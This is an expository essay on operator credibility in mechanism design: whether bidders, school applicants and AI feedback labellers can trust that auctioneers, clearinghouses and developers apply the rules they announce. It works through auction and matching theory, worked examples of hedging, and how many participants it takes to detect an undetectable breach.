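# Whether people believe the announced rules: operator credibility in auctions, matching and AI feedback

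## How a promise about rules can fail to be believed

Many institutions collect private reports from people and apply an announced rule to reach a decision. An auction house collects bids and determines the winner and the price. A clearinghouse for medical residencies collects rankings from graduates and hospitals and assigns graduates to posts. A company that builds chatbots may collect ratings and opinions from its users and adjust its models in response. Economists call the rule that turns reports into an outcome a mechanism, and whoever runs it is the operator. Mechanism design, the study of how to choose such rules, became a practical discipline in the 1990s, when economists designed auctions for radio spectrum and reformed the American residency match, as Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024).

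People who take part in a mechanism have to decide whether to report honestly. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. School assignment shows why designers value this property. The immediate acceptance or "Boston" mechanism is common but not strategy-proof. A family that ranks an unattainable school first may find that its realistic choices have already filled up. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023) describes evidence from Boston that some families took this into account and others did not, and that many children left without a place could have had one if their families had ranked schools more strategically. A strategy-proof mechanism spares families this calculation and lets a school district give everyone the same advice, to rank schools in the order they like them.

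That advice is sound only if the operator follows the stated rule. Commitment is the operator's ability to bind itself to a rule before it sees the reports. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) points out that the standard theory assumes this ability. In the usual model, participants cheat whenever they would gain from it, while the auctioneer keeps to the rules even when breaking them would be profitable. Announcing a rule in full does not commit the operator to it, because the operator can still depart from it once the reports are in. Conversely, *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes protocols in which a designer fixes the whole mechanism in advance but reveals only certain facts about it, including that honest reporting is in the participant's interest.

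### Three standard procedures

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Someone who values a painting at $40 and bids $40 gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less than their value, by an amount that depends on their guesses about their rivals. The format is therefore not strategy-proof, but the winner can check the price without anyone's help because it is their own bid.

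In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Li considers a bidder who values the object at $40 and wonders about bidding $50. If the best rival bid is $30, bids of $40 and $50 both win at a price of $30. The higher bid changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder pays more than the object is worth to them. Bidding below $40 cannot lower the price the bidder pays, but it can lose them an object worth buying. Bidding one's true value is therefore safe, provided that the price really is the second-highest bid.

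The winner of a second-price auction has no easy way to know whether the price came from a real bid. In an example from Akbarpour and Li, a bidder bids $100, wins, and pays $99. A rival may have bid $99, or the best rival bid may have been $70 and the auctioneer made up the difference. The bill looks the same in both cases, which is why Vickrey described the first-price auction, by contrast, as "automatically self-policing". Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if its operator gains nothing from undetectable breaches of this kind. A bidder who suspects invented bids has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them, much as in a first-price auction. This is called hedging, which means misreporting to protect against the chance that the stated rule is not the one in use.

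Letting bidders watch one another's bids could weaken their incentive to bid honestly. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, show that keeping a mechanism strategy-proof often requires the operator to hide earlier moves from people who move later. If a late bidder could see an earlier bid, they might react to it, and the early bidder could no longer be sure that honesty is best whatever the other does. Auction sites such as eBay compromise by showing the losing bids so far and concealing the highest. Secrecy during the bidding protects the incentive to be honest but removes one way to check the operator.

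Deferred acceptance matches applicants to schools, or graduates to hospitals. Each applicant proposes to the first choice on their list. Each school provisionally holds the proposals it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants propose to their next choice, and the schools compare them with the applicants they already hold, sometimes dropping one to make room. The rounds continue until no rejected applicant has a school left to try, and the provisional places then become final. An applicant rejected by a famous school therefore has the same chance at their second choice as someone who ranked it first.

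Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for the side that proposes. Before economists redesigned the American residency match, hospitals proposed, yet the operator wrongly assured students that they could safely rank honestly. Google made a similar error when it began to sell advertising by auction and presented its format as strategy-proof. Li regards both claims as genuine mistakes, but participants would still have been right to discount them.

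### Four kinds of doubt

In *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017), Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues reviewed markets in several countries and found that a substantial share of participants misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance, even where honesty is their best policy. Distrust of the operator is one possible reason, but studies often don't separate it from other reasons.

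Some participants suspect that the operator breaks the rule. Rees-Jones and Shorrer quote a study based on interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, which used strategy-proof algorithms but limited how many schools a family could list. Some parents believed that "the system" would treat a fourth or fifth choice as willingness to accept an unpopular school, skip the choices above it and send the child there to fill a seat, so they listed only one or two schools. Under the stated rule, this gained them nothing and raised the risk of getting no place at all.

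People may also worry that other participants are lying or gaming the procedure. In a strategy-proof mechanism, this should not affect what they report, because it does not change their best strategy. Yet Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov using top trading cycles, another strategy-proof way to assign places, in which subjects became less truthful after learning that others were misreporting.

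A person may also trust the operator to apply the rule exactly and still fear that someone will later use their report against them. A bidder in a second-price auction reveals the most they would pay, and a seller who remembers the figure can set a higher minimum price next time. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020) gives the hypothetical case of a university admissions committee that sells one applicant information about two others' first choices, which lets the buyer rank strategically and get a place. Publishing every report would help to expose a dishonest operator, but it would also let anyone use those reports against the people who submitted them.

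Misunderstanding can also cause misreports, even when people trust the operator. Li describes a laboratory study by Kagel, Harstad and Levin in which subjects bid 30 times in a row, either in second-price auctions or in ascending auctions, where the price climbs until one bidder is left. The two formats are equivalent in theory, but the price settled at the second-highest value in 76 percent of the ascending auctions and in no more than 20 percent of the second-price ones. Li's explanation is that a bidder in a sealed second-price auction has to compare strategies case by case, and that someone who loses track may be tempted to bid above their value to improve the chance of winning. A bidder who feared that the operator would invent a second bid would instead bid below their value, so the direction of a mistake can help to distinguish confusion from suspicion.

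Honest reports are ambiguous too. In an experiment that Rees-Jones and Shorrer review, Guillen and Veszteg altered deferred acceptance so that the best strategy was to list schools in reverse order of preference. Only 16 percent of subjects did so, while 68 percent reported honestly in the ordinary version, where honesty is the best strategy. Many people who report honestly may just be writing down the obvious list, in which case their honesty is poor evidence that they understand the rule or trust the operator.

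Only the suspicion of rule-breaking and the fear of later use concern the operator's credibility. To isolate them, a researcher has to ask about each doubt separately. *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018), by Rees-Jones and Skowronek, is unusually careful to do this. Its survey asked medical students whether they trusted residencies to rank candidates on a truthful assessment of quality, other students to rank truthfully, and the clearinghouse to run the algorithm honestly. Only the question about the clearinghouse measures trust in the operator.

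### A worked example of hedging

Suppose five users tell a developer how strict a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and they report 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The developer has promised to adopt the median, the middle report, so the result is 5. Each user wants a result as close as possible to their own ideal, which economists call having single-peaked preferences. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, explains that the median rule is strategy-proof for such preferences, meaning that no user can get a better result by misreporting. The user at 8 cannot raise the median by reporting 10, because the middle report would still be 5. Reporting a number below 5 could only move the result further from 8.

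This user, however, suspects that the developer actually takes the mean. Reporting 10 would then move the result from 5.4 to 5.8, and it would do no harm if the developer used the median after all. Under the median, exaggerating hurts the user only when their report is pivotal, meaning it decides the outcome. If the others report 2, 3, 9 and 10, an honest 8 is the median and gives the user the result they want, while a report of 10 moves the result to 9.

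| Rule actually in use | Others at 2, 3, 5, 9: user reports 8 | Others at 2, 3, 5, 9: user reports 10 | Others at 2, 3, 9, 10: user reports 8 | Others at 2, 3, 9, 10: user reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 5.33 | 5.67 | 6.67 | 7.33 |
| Mean | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |

The user does not know what the others will report. Suppose the user believes that the developer uses the mean with probability p, and that the others stand at 2, 3, 9 and 10 with probability q and at 2, 3, 5 and 9 otherwise. If the developer uses the mean, exaggerating brings the result 0.4 points closer to 8 in either case. If the developer uses the median, exaggerating moves the result one point further from 8, but only with probability q. A user who cares about the expected distance from 8 will therefore exaggerate when 0.4p is greater than q(1 − p).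 If q is 10 percent, p has to exceed 20 percent. If q is 2 percent, p has to exceed only about 5 percent. A user who is sure of not being pivotal, so that q is zero, will exaggerate whenever p is above zero.

Larger groups do not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Among 1,001 users who report whole numbers, the same exaggeration moves the mean by only 0.002, but it changes the median only if the two middle reports among the other thousand differ and the higher one is above 8, which is unlikely unless opinion divides evenly at that point. The median gives people only a weak incentive to be honest, because a lie usually does the liar no harm, and a small doubt about whether the median will be used can outweigh that incentive. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) states that the case for honesty under the median requires its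 use to be common knowledge.

Their laboratory experiment suggests that the incentive to report honestly is weak even when the operator is not suspect. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects. When the division was the mean of their proposals, subjects made extreme proposals wherever the best exaggeration was easy to work out. Under an adapted median rule, the subject in the median position mostly reported honestly in cases where it was a natural equilibrium for everyone to do so. Subjects who were not pivotal were less reliably honest, although honesty would not have made them worse off.

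The table shows that a user can still gain by exaggerating when the highest and lowest reports are dropped and the rest are averaged. The user's 10 is dropped, but the 9 that would otherwise have been dropped now counts. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) prove in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* that under any such trimming short of the median itself, all but at most one participant report an extreme in equilibrium. In their experiment, subjects misreported about as much with light trimming as with none.

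Ski judges showed less favouritism after a rule change. Until the 2018/19 season, freeski halfpipe competitions averaged the scores of five judges; from then on, organisers used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, examined 29,383 scores from before and after the change. Under simple averaging, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. With trimming, they gave them 0.10 points less in men's events and 0.21 more in women's. The panels grew at the same time, so trimming may not explain the whole difference. Concern for reputation is a plausible reason for the change in scoring, since the official results list each judge's score and strike out the discarded ones. Unlike the suspicious chatbot user,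 these judges could see the new rule applied after every run.

The example simplifies a real problem in training AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the outputs people prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two recent methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single labeller who overstates a preference can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Their own method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and builds on the median of the estimates. Under added assumptions, labellers can gain only a little by misreporting, and less as each supplies more comparisons. But labellers have to take the developer's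 word that training uses the median.

### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can show which breaches an operator could hide and which would benefit it, but not how many people suspect them. Cryptographers have built ways for an operator to prove that it followed a rule, but whether ordinary participants find these proofs convincing is a separate question. In laboratory experiments, researchers can give an operator a real opportunity to cheat and record how people report in response. The stakes in these experiments are small and the setting is artificial, a complaint of the game theorist Robert Aumann that Krumer and colleagues quote. Records from auctions and matching markets involve serious money and careers, though researchers seldom know what participants wanted and so struggle to identify misreports. Researchers can ask about beliefs directly in surveys, but someone who voices distrust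 may still report honestly. Much of the evidence on public input to AI models comes from the developers themselves, who decide what to publish about the reports they collected and how they used them.

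## What theory shows about auctioneers who can cheat unseen

An auctioneer can invent a $99 rival bid because the winner sees only the bill. Akbarpour and Li built a model that accounts for what bidders can't see, which lets them test any auction format for ways the auctioneer could cheat undetected.

### What each bidder can see

In the model, the auction is a series of private telephone calls. The auctioneer announces the rules, then calls one bidder at a time and asks a question, such as "What do you bid?" or "Will you pay $60?" After each reply, the auctioneer can call someone else or end the auction by choosing a winner and a price. Bidders know what was said on their own calls, whether they won and what they paid, but nothing about anyone else's calls.

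A bidder has an innocent explanation for what they see if, for some possible values of the other bidders, an honest auctioneer would have made the same calls to this bidder and sent the same bill. A safe deviation is a departure from the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, whatever the bidders' true values. The explanations need not agree. A winner who pays $99 can suppose that a rival bid $99, while the rival who really bid $70 knows only that they lost. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation earns the auctioneer more on average than following the rules.

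Cheating can also begin before the final bill. Akbarpour and Li imagine a broker who passes a seller's price on to a buyer and takes a 10 percent commission. The broker can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference without the buyer or the seller being able to tell.

If all bidders announced their bids aloud at the same moment, the auctioneer could hide nothing. But many bidders take part online or by telephone, and those in the room often signal with a nod or a raised pencil that others miss. Vickrey suggested handing the sale to a third party with no stake in the price, but auction houses usually take a percentage of it. Akbarpour and Li report that in January 2020, Christie's and Sotheby's shares started at 25 percent and fell to 13.5 percent for the most expensive lots.

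Bidders could also compare their bids after the sale. In a second-price auction, this makes the auctioneer's promise credible only if every bidder takes part. If one bidder stays silent, the auctioneer can claim that the inflated price was that bidder's bid.

### The trilemma

An auction is static if each bidder acts exactly once, knowing nothing about what the others have done. Static auctions are quick and don't require bidders to be available at the same time. Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction in a standard class is static, strategy-proof and credible at once.

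The class covers auctions of a single object in which only the winner pays. Each bidder knows what the object is worth to them, and these values are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The distribution must be "regular", a technical condition that holds for evenly spread values, among others. The auction must also be optimal, meaning no other auction that bidders would willingly join earns the seller more on average. An optimal auction in this setting has a reserve price, and the seller keeps the object if no bid reaches it.

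| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch (the price falls until someone claims the object) | No | No | Yes |

Within this class, any two of the three properties single out one format, apart from some technical exceptions.

Only the first-price auction is both static and credible. In any static auction, the auctioneer hears from everyone before naming a price. Suppose a winner who sent a particular report might owe either $60 or $80, depending on what the others reported. When the rules set the price at $60, the auctioneer can charge $80, and the winner will assume that the others' reports justified it. This temptation disappears only if each report fixes the price its sender would pay for winning, so that the report is a bid in the ordinary sense. An optimal auction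 must also give the object to the bidder who values it most, if that value exceeds the reserve. Bidders with higher values bid more, so the highest bid has to win.

The resulting first-price auction is credible because any deviation that bidders can't detect and that ends in a sale still charges some bidder their own bid, and the auctioneer already collects the highest bid by following the rules.

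If losers can pay too, more static formats become credible, such as a first-price auction with an entry fee. The all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid, is also credible, but only if the object costs the seller nothing to provide. In each format, a bidder's own bid determines what they owe if they win and what they owe if they lose. Except in degenerate cases, none of these formats is strategy-proof.

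The ascending auction makes the winner's price depend on rivals' values without giving the auctioneer the same opportunity to cheat. The price rises in small steps, and at each step bidders say only whether they are still in. When one bidder remains, that bidder pays the last price they accepted. Everyone who might still win has given the same answers, so the auctioneer never learns how much more the winner would have paid. Akbarpour and Li show that, at some point before the price is settled, any other strategy-proof format in the class separates bidders who might still win, for example those who would pay $80 from those who would pay only $60. The auctioneer can then exploit the difference, which in a second-price auction means exaggerating the second bid. In more elaborate formats, the auctioneer may have to lie to bidders about each other's answers partway through.

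### Why fake bids do not pay in an ascending auction

An auctioneer in an ascending auction can still call out bids that nobody made. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the object is worth nothing to the seller. The optimal reserve is 50, the price that maximises average revenue from a single bidder. One bidder drops out at 60. The auctioneer can sell to the other at 60, or pretend that the rival is still bidding and ask for 70. There is a three in four chance that the remaining bidder will pay 70, but a bidder who quits can't return, so a failed bluff leaves the object unsold. The bluff therefore earns 52.5 on average, less than the certain 60, and higher bluffs earn even less.

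The result depends on the reserve. If the auction had opened at 20 and one bidder had dropped out immediately, the auctioneer would earn 31.25 on average by bluffing up to 50, instead of 20.

The general proof works by contradiction. Under the stated rules, a bidder does best by staying in until the price reaches their value, and this remains true under any safe deviation. If a safe deviation raised average revenue, the auctioneer could announce it as the official rule and bidders would behave as before. The new auction would earn more than the optimal one, which is impossible. The proof also requires that bidders look alike to the auctioneer. If one bidder is likely to have a higher value, the auctioneer would gain by secretly holding that bidder to a higher reserve, unless the announced rules already treat the bidders differently.

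An auctioneer's gain from cheating also depends on how much they know about bidders' values. *Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) studies sellers who bid on their own goods under false names. A seller who knew every bidder's value could push the price in an ascending auction to just below the highest value. Among optimal auctions in which everyone can see every bid, only the Dutch auction, with a suitable reserve, gives such a seller no reason to place a fake bid, because any fake bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with the object. Komo and colleagues also point out that bidders' values in art auctions may be strongly correlated, so the fake bids auction houses are known for could be profitable.

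### How much distrust justifies bidding low

An auction is either credible or not, but bidders can suspect the auctioneer to different degrees. Suppose an auctioneer promises a second-price auction with no reserve price to two bidders, whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100. The bidders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. Both expect the price to be *a* times the highest bid plus (1 − *a*) times the second-highest, where *a* ranges from 0, if they expect the auctioneer to be honest, to 1, if they expect the winner to pay their full bid.

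Suppose the rival bids some fraction c of their value. A bid of b then wins with probability b/(100c), provided it is no higher than the rival's largest possible bid. When it wins, the rival's bid averages b/2. The expected price on winning is therefore ab + (1 − a)b/2, which simplifies to (1 + a)b/2. A bidder with value v can expect a gain of

b/(100c) × [v − (1 + a)b/2].

This is largest when (1 + a)b = v, so the best bid is

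b = v/(1 + a).

The fraction c cancels out. If both bidders use this formula, neither can gain by changing, so it is an equilibrium. At a = 0 each bids their full value, as in an honest second-price auction. At a = 1 everyone expects the auctioneer to charge the full bid, so this is in effect a first-price auction, and each bids half their value, the standard equilibrium with two such bidders.

The higher of the two values averages 66.7 and the lower 33.3. Average revenue is therefore [66.7a + 33.3(1 − a)]/(1 + a), which equals 33.3 for every a because the lower bids exactly offset the overcharging. The bidder with the higher value still wins, and bidders gain as much on average as they would with an honest auctioneer.

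Bidders do lose their simple strategy, because they now have to estimate both a and how their rivals' values are distributed. Mistakes can be expensive. Suppose a is 0.5 and the rival follows the formula. A bidder with a value of 80 should bid 53.3, for an average gain of 32. If they trust the auctioneer and bid 80, they gain only 23.3 on average.

Distrust costs the seller nothing here only if the bidders' suspicions are accurate. The table shows what happens when they are not.

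| Share a that bidders expect | Bid by someone with value 80 | Average revenue if a is correct | Average revenue if the auctioneer is honest | Average revenue if the auctioneer charges the full bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| 0.5 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 40 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

An honest auctioneer loses a third of the revenue when bidders half distrust the auction, while an auctioneer who cheats trusting bidders doubles the revenue. Auctioneers therefore have a financial reason to convince bidders that they are honest, whether or not they are.

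Porter and Shoham (2004) derived a matching formula in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions* from a slightly different assumption. Their seller charges the winner's full bid with a known probability P and is otherwise honest. With N bidders and evenly spread values, each bids (N − 1)/(N − 1 + P) of their value v, or v/(1 + P) when there are two bidders. These lower bids reduce even an honest seller's revenue, but the loss shrinks as the number of bidders grows. When P is 0.5, the loss is 33 percent with two bidders, 11 percent with five and about 5 percent with ten.

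Honest sellers might respond by giving up the second-price format. Porter and Shoham describe a model by Rothkopf and Harstad in which sellers know how likely they are to cheat and choose between first-price and second-price sealed-bid auctions. In equilibrium, only those most likely to cheat choose the second-price auction, so bidders can take that choice as a warning.

### Sellers with private costs

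Akbarpour and Li assume that bidders know the correct reserve price. In many informal sales they don't, because the reserve depends on something only the seller knows, such as what a house is worth to its owner. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the optimal first-price auction is not credible in that case.

In one example, each of two bidders values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost of selling it is either 0 or 0.7. A seller with cost 0 should let both bidders choose between bids of 1 and 5/3, while a seller with cost 0.7 should accept only a bid of 2. Suppose the cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. Under the rules, the seller will earn 5/3 whatever the second bidder does. The seller can earn more by telling the second bidder that the cost is 0.7 and the minimum bid is therefore 2. Half the time,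 the second bidder pays 2. Otherwise, the seller accepts the first bidder's offer of 5/3. The lie raises the seller's average earnings from 1.67 to 1.83, and neither bidder can detect it because each has seen exactly what an honest seller might have shown them.

In this small example, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of 2, which would earn just as much. This fix doesn't work when costs and values can fall anywhere in a range. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller then has a profitable safe deviation in virtually every case. The seller raises the last bidder's reserve if the earlier bidders have bid high, and lowers it slightly if they have all declined. In the second case, the last bidder doesn't know the others have dropped out and still bids as if facing competition. No other static auction is both optimal and credible in this setting. Once bidders anticipate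 these deviations, they bid less, so the seller's inability to commit reduces the seller's own profit.

The Dutch auction can also fail to be credible, because the seller can quietly lower the reserve for the last bidder. The optimal ascending auction remains credible because a seller who has an offer from one bidder earns more by asking whether a second will beat the current price, and then returning to the first, than by demanding an inflated minimum from the second.

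A simpler remedy is to announce the reserve publicly before talking to anyone. Even announcing a common deadline for bids can be enough, provided the seller learns nothing about bidders' intentions before then. But a seller who makes public announcements can still strike a secret deal with one bidder. In the same example, a seller with cost 0 approaches the first bidder before announcing the reserve and invites a bid of 1.48. If the bidder agrees, the seller announces a reserve of 2. If the second bidder won't pay that, the seller privately sells to the first at 1.48.

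For a first bidder who values the object at 2, the deal is worth 0.26 on average, compared with at most 0.25 from the honest auction. The seller's average revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.74. The second bidder loses, because a second bidder with a value of 2 now has to pay the full 2. Banchio and colleagues show that the optimal ascending auction also resists deals of this kind, at least when the seller approaches only one bidder, before the bidding starts.

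### Hiding the losing bids

To run a second-price auction, the seller needs to know who has the highest value and what the second-highest value is. The seller does not need to know how far the other bidders' values fall below that price, and those bidders may prefer to keep this private. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that protecting this information gives the seller an opportunity to cheat.

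Suppose three bidders value an item at 100, 10 and 1. The seller privately asks each whether their value is at least 100, then at least 99, and so on downwards. The first bidder to say yes wins and the second to say yes sets the price, so the questions stop at 10 and the third bidder's value stays hidden. But the seller learns that the winner would pay 100 before learning that the price should be 10. The seller can charge 100, and the winner will suppose that a rival was willing to pay the same.

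If the questions start at the lowest price, the seller doesn't learn the most the winner would pay. But the third bidder accepts a price of 1 and refuses 2, which reveals that bidder's exact value.

With at least three bidders and three possible values, no sequence of private questions avoids the problem. When the seller asks the first question whose answer reveals anything, the other bidders might all have the highest possible value. The result would then be the same whichever lower value the questioned bidder had. Privacy therefore requires the same answer for all those lower values, so the question can reveal only whether this bidder has the highest possible value. If the answer is yes, the seller knows how the bidder would answer every later question. The seller can then work out the true result with the others and send this bidder a false set of questions that supports the highest plausible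 price.

The proof requires the seller to choose its private questions without randomizing. It uses a weaker form of credibility, which rules out only safe deviations that sometimes raise revenue and never lower it. The conflict therefore holds even when the seller is risk-averse or knows nothing about how bidders' values are distributed.

With n bidders whose values are evenly spread between L and U, cheating in the descending version raises the average price by about (U − L)/(n + 1). For three bidders with values between 0 and 100, the average price rises from 50 to about 75. Nakamura and Okamoto also show that when values are whole numbers starting at zero, a credible private procedure for a second-price sale can fully protect at most two bidders.

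The ascending version, which has no reserve price, is credible only if the seller has to sell. When all but one bidder have refused to pay 1, the rules give the object to the remaining bidder for nothing. A seller who was free to keep the object would lose nothing by asking that bidder for 1. Telling every bidder the price and who set it can make the auction credible while keeping the lower losing bids private, but it reveals the price-setter's value to everyone. Cryptographic methods offer another way around these trade-offs.

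### When bidders cannot hold to their bids

A first-price auction protects a bidder only if a bid of 40 means they will not pay more than 40. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) drops that assumption. Bidders send private messages to a platform, which chooses one bidder and makes them a take-it-or-leave-it offer. That bidder accepts any price up to their true value, whatever they said earlier.

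In a first-price auction with two bidders and values evenly spread between 0 and 100, a bid of 40 reveals a value of 80. The platform can ignore the bid and ask for 80, possibly later or through another company, leaving the bidder no gain. So the first-price auction, though credible, is not "very credible". Sornwanee proves that with a single bidder, only one outcome is very credible, provided the possible messages can be listed one by one. The platform charges 50 whatever the bidder says, because if some messages led to a lower price, the bidder would always send one of those.

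Sornwanee considers digital platforms that collect information from ordinary use, including free text, and later use it to set prices or allocate scarce goods. Users may not know the rule behind these decisions and cannot enforce it. Credibility in Akbarpour and Li's sense is too weak here, because it assumes that a bidder can hold the operator to the terms of the bid.

### From opportunity to behaviour

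No proof can show whether real sellers take these opportunities. Scruples or fear for their reputation may stop them. Akbarpour and Li note that reputation depends on how often deviations are discovered, and a safe deviation is by definition one that no bidder can detect at the time. Advertisers who buy in thousands of online auctions might still find a pattern in their bills, but bidders for a state-owned company that is sold only once have no such record to study.

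Bidders may also misjudge the seller or fail to work out what their suspicions imply for their bids, though equilibrium formulas assume they do neither. When two bidders face a seller who can charge anything up to the winning bid, the formulas predict that each will bid half their value. In the laboratory auctions of Dianat and Freer's *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), sellers had this power, and most bidders bid considerably more than half their value.

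## What theory shows about detecting broken rules in matching and voting

Akbarpour and Li could ignore any breach that would not raise an auctioneer's revenue, but a school district has no such obvious aim. It might favour an official's child, balance enrolment between neighbourhoods without announcing it, or make a mistake. In *Transparent matching mechanisms*, Möller (2026) therefore assumes nothing about what the operator wants.

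In Möller's model, the operator announces a strategy-proof rule for giving each person at most one place, collects private rankings and publishes the full list of who got what. Each participant knows the announced rule and everyone's priority at each school, but sees only their own ranking. The operator may have used a different rule. A deviation from the announced rule, deliberate or accidental, is safe if no participant would notice it. A mechanism is transparent if it has no safe deviations.

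### Hiding a trade

Top trading cycles lets people trade their priority at schools. Each school points to its highest-priority person, and each person points to their favourite school. This always creates at least one loop. Everyone in a loop gets the school they point to and leaves, and the process repeats with whoever remains. The result is efficient, meaning no other assignment would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

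Möller's example has two people, say Ana and Ben, and two schools, North and South. Ana has priority at North and Ben at South, but each prefers the other school. Top trading cycles lets them swap, so both get their first choice. A dishonest operator can instead leave Ana at North and Ben at South. Ana sees Ben at the school where he has priority and assumes he wanted it, and Ben assumes the same about her. Both are worse off, but neither has grounds for complaint unless they compare rankings.

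Möller suggests that a district might announce an efficient rule to encourage families to take part, then depart from it to meet a hidden quota for regions, genders or social groups. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which excludes a breach if the promised outcome would have been at least as good for everyone and better for someone, so it doesn't cover what happened to Ana and Ben. This definition makes sense for an operator with no reason to harm everyone, but it misses some mistakes and hidden quotas.

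Among efficient strategy-proof rules, only sequential dictatorships are transparent. In these rules, one person picks first, and who picks next depends only on what earlier people took. Anyone who can see the full assignment can work out the order and which places were left on their turn, so the first person denied their best remaining place will know. Every other efficient strategy-proof rule either involves trades like Ana and Ben's or lets one person's ranking change other people's places without changing that person's own place. Möller shows how an operator could exploit either feature.

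### What a promise of deferred acceptance guarantees

A matching is stable if no applicant would rather have no place, an empty place, or a place held by someone with lower priority for it. Deferred acceptance with applicants proposing is the only strategy-proof rule that always produces a stable matching. It is transparent only when it amounts to a serial dictatorship, in which applicants choose in a fixed order, for example when every school ranks applicants by the same exam score.

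Otherwise, some breaches can go unnoticed. Möller shows that a departure from deferred acceptance is safe from detection if and only if it always produces a stable matching.

The proof has two cases. If a matching is unstable, at least one person can see, alone, something that deferred acceptance never produces, such as someone with lower priority holding a place they wanted. That person then knows the rule was broken. If the matching is stable, each person can suppose that everyone else got their first choice, in which case deferred acceptance would have produced exactly this matching.

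Announcing deferred acceptance therefore commits the operator to some stable matching. Announcing top trading cycles doesn't commit the operator to efficiency in the same way, because a missed trade depends on what two or more people wanted. In 2005, Boston's school district chose deferred acceptance over top trading cycles, partly because a committee thought that trading behind the scenes would make assignments less transparent, a judgement that Möller's results support.

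But some stable matchings are much better for applicants than others. Under deferred acceptance as announced, Ana and Ben apply to their favourite schools and get in. If the operator secretly lets the schools propose instead, North makes an offer to Ana and South makes one to Ben. Neither gets a better offer, so they end up where the dishonest operator put them before. This matching is stable, and again neither applicant can detect the switch.

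The switch also gives applicants a reason to hedge. If schools propose, Ana can gain by leaving North off her list. North then offers its place to Ben, who gives up South, and South offers its place to Ana. But if Ben prefers South, he keeps it and Ana gets no place.

Möller also considers an operator that can guarantee that any rule it secretly uses will still be strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance is then fully transparent, because no other stable rule is strategy-proof. Breaches of top trading cycles can still go undetected under certain patterns of priority among four or more people. But applicants would have to trust the operator's guarantee, since they cannot see which rule it uses.

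### How many people it takes to expose a breach

Districts don't always publish the full assignment, and a family may know only its own result. Grigoryan and Möller, in *Auditability in School Choice*, ask how many applicants would then have to pool their information to expose a breach. A group detects a breach if no possible rankings and priorities of the people outside it could have led the announced rule to give every member the place they received. The auditability index of a rule φ is

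#φ = max over θ and μ ≠ φ(θ) of min{|A′| : A′ detects μ}.

Here θ stands for everyone's rankings and priorities, μ is an assignment that differs from the correct one, and |A′| is the number of people in the group A′. Each wrong assignment has a smallest group that could expose it. The index is the size of the largest of these groups.

Serial dictatorship has an index of 2. If the operator breaks the rule, the first person in the order who didn't get the place they should have must have lost it to someone later in the order. Together, the two can show that the later person received a place the earlier one preferred to their own.

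Immediate acceptance also has an index of 2. It fills places round by round and never takes back an acceptance. If the rule is broken, one applicant misses a school they wanted while another gets in despite ranking it lower, or despite ranking it the same and having lower priority. Together, those two applicants have enough information to show that the rule was broken.

For deferred acceptance, the index equals the total number of applicants. Adding a third applicant, Cara, shows why. She has top priority at her first choice, a third school called West. She has second priority at both North and South, ahead of Ben at North and Ana at South. An honest operator gives all three applicants their first choices, but a dishonest one again puts Ana in North and Ben in South.

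This time, Ana and Ben compare rankings and find that both would have liked to swap. That still does not prove a breach, because Cara might have applied to South first. She would have displaced Ana, who would have gone to North and displaced Ben. Ben would then have gone to South and displaced Cara, who would have ended up at West. The result would be the one they see, and only Cara's ranking can rule this out. Ana and Cara cannot expose the breach without Ben, who might have wanted South all along, and Ben and Cara cannot expose it without Ana, who might have wanted North all along.

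This worst case exaggerates the danger, because it involves only breaches that keep the matching stable. If the operator gives a place to someone with lower priority than an applicant who preferred it to their own place, those two people can prove the breach together.

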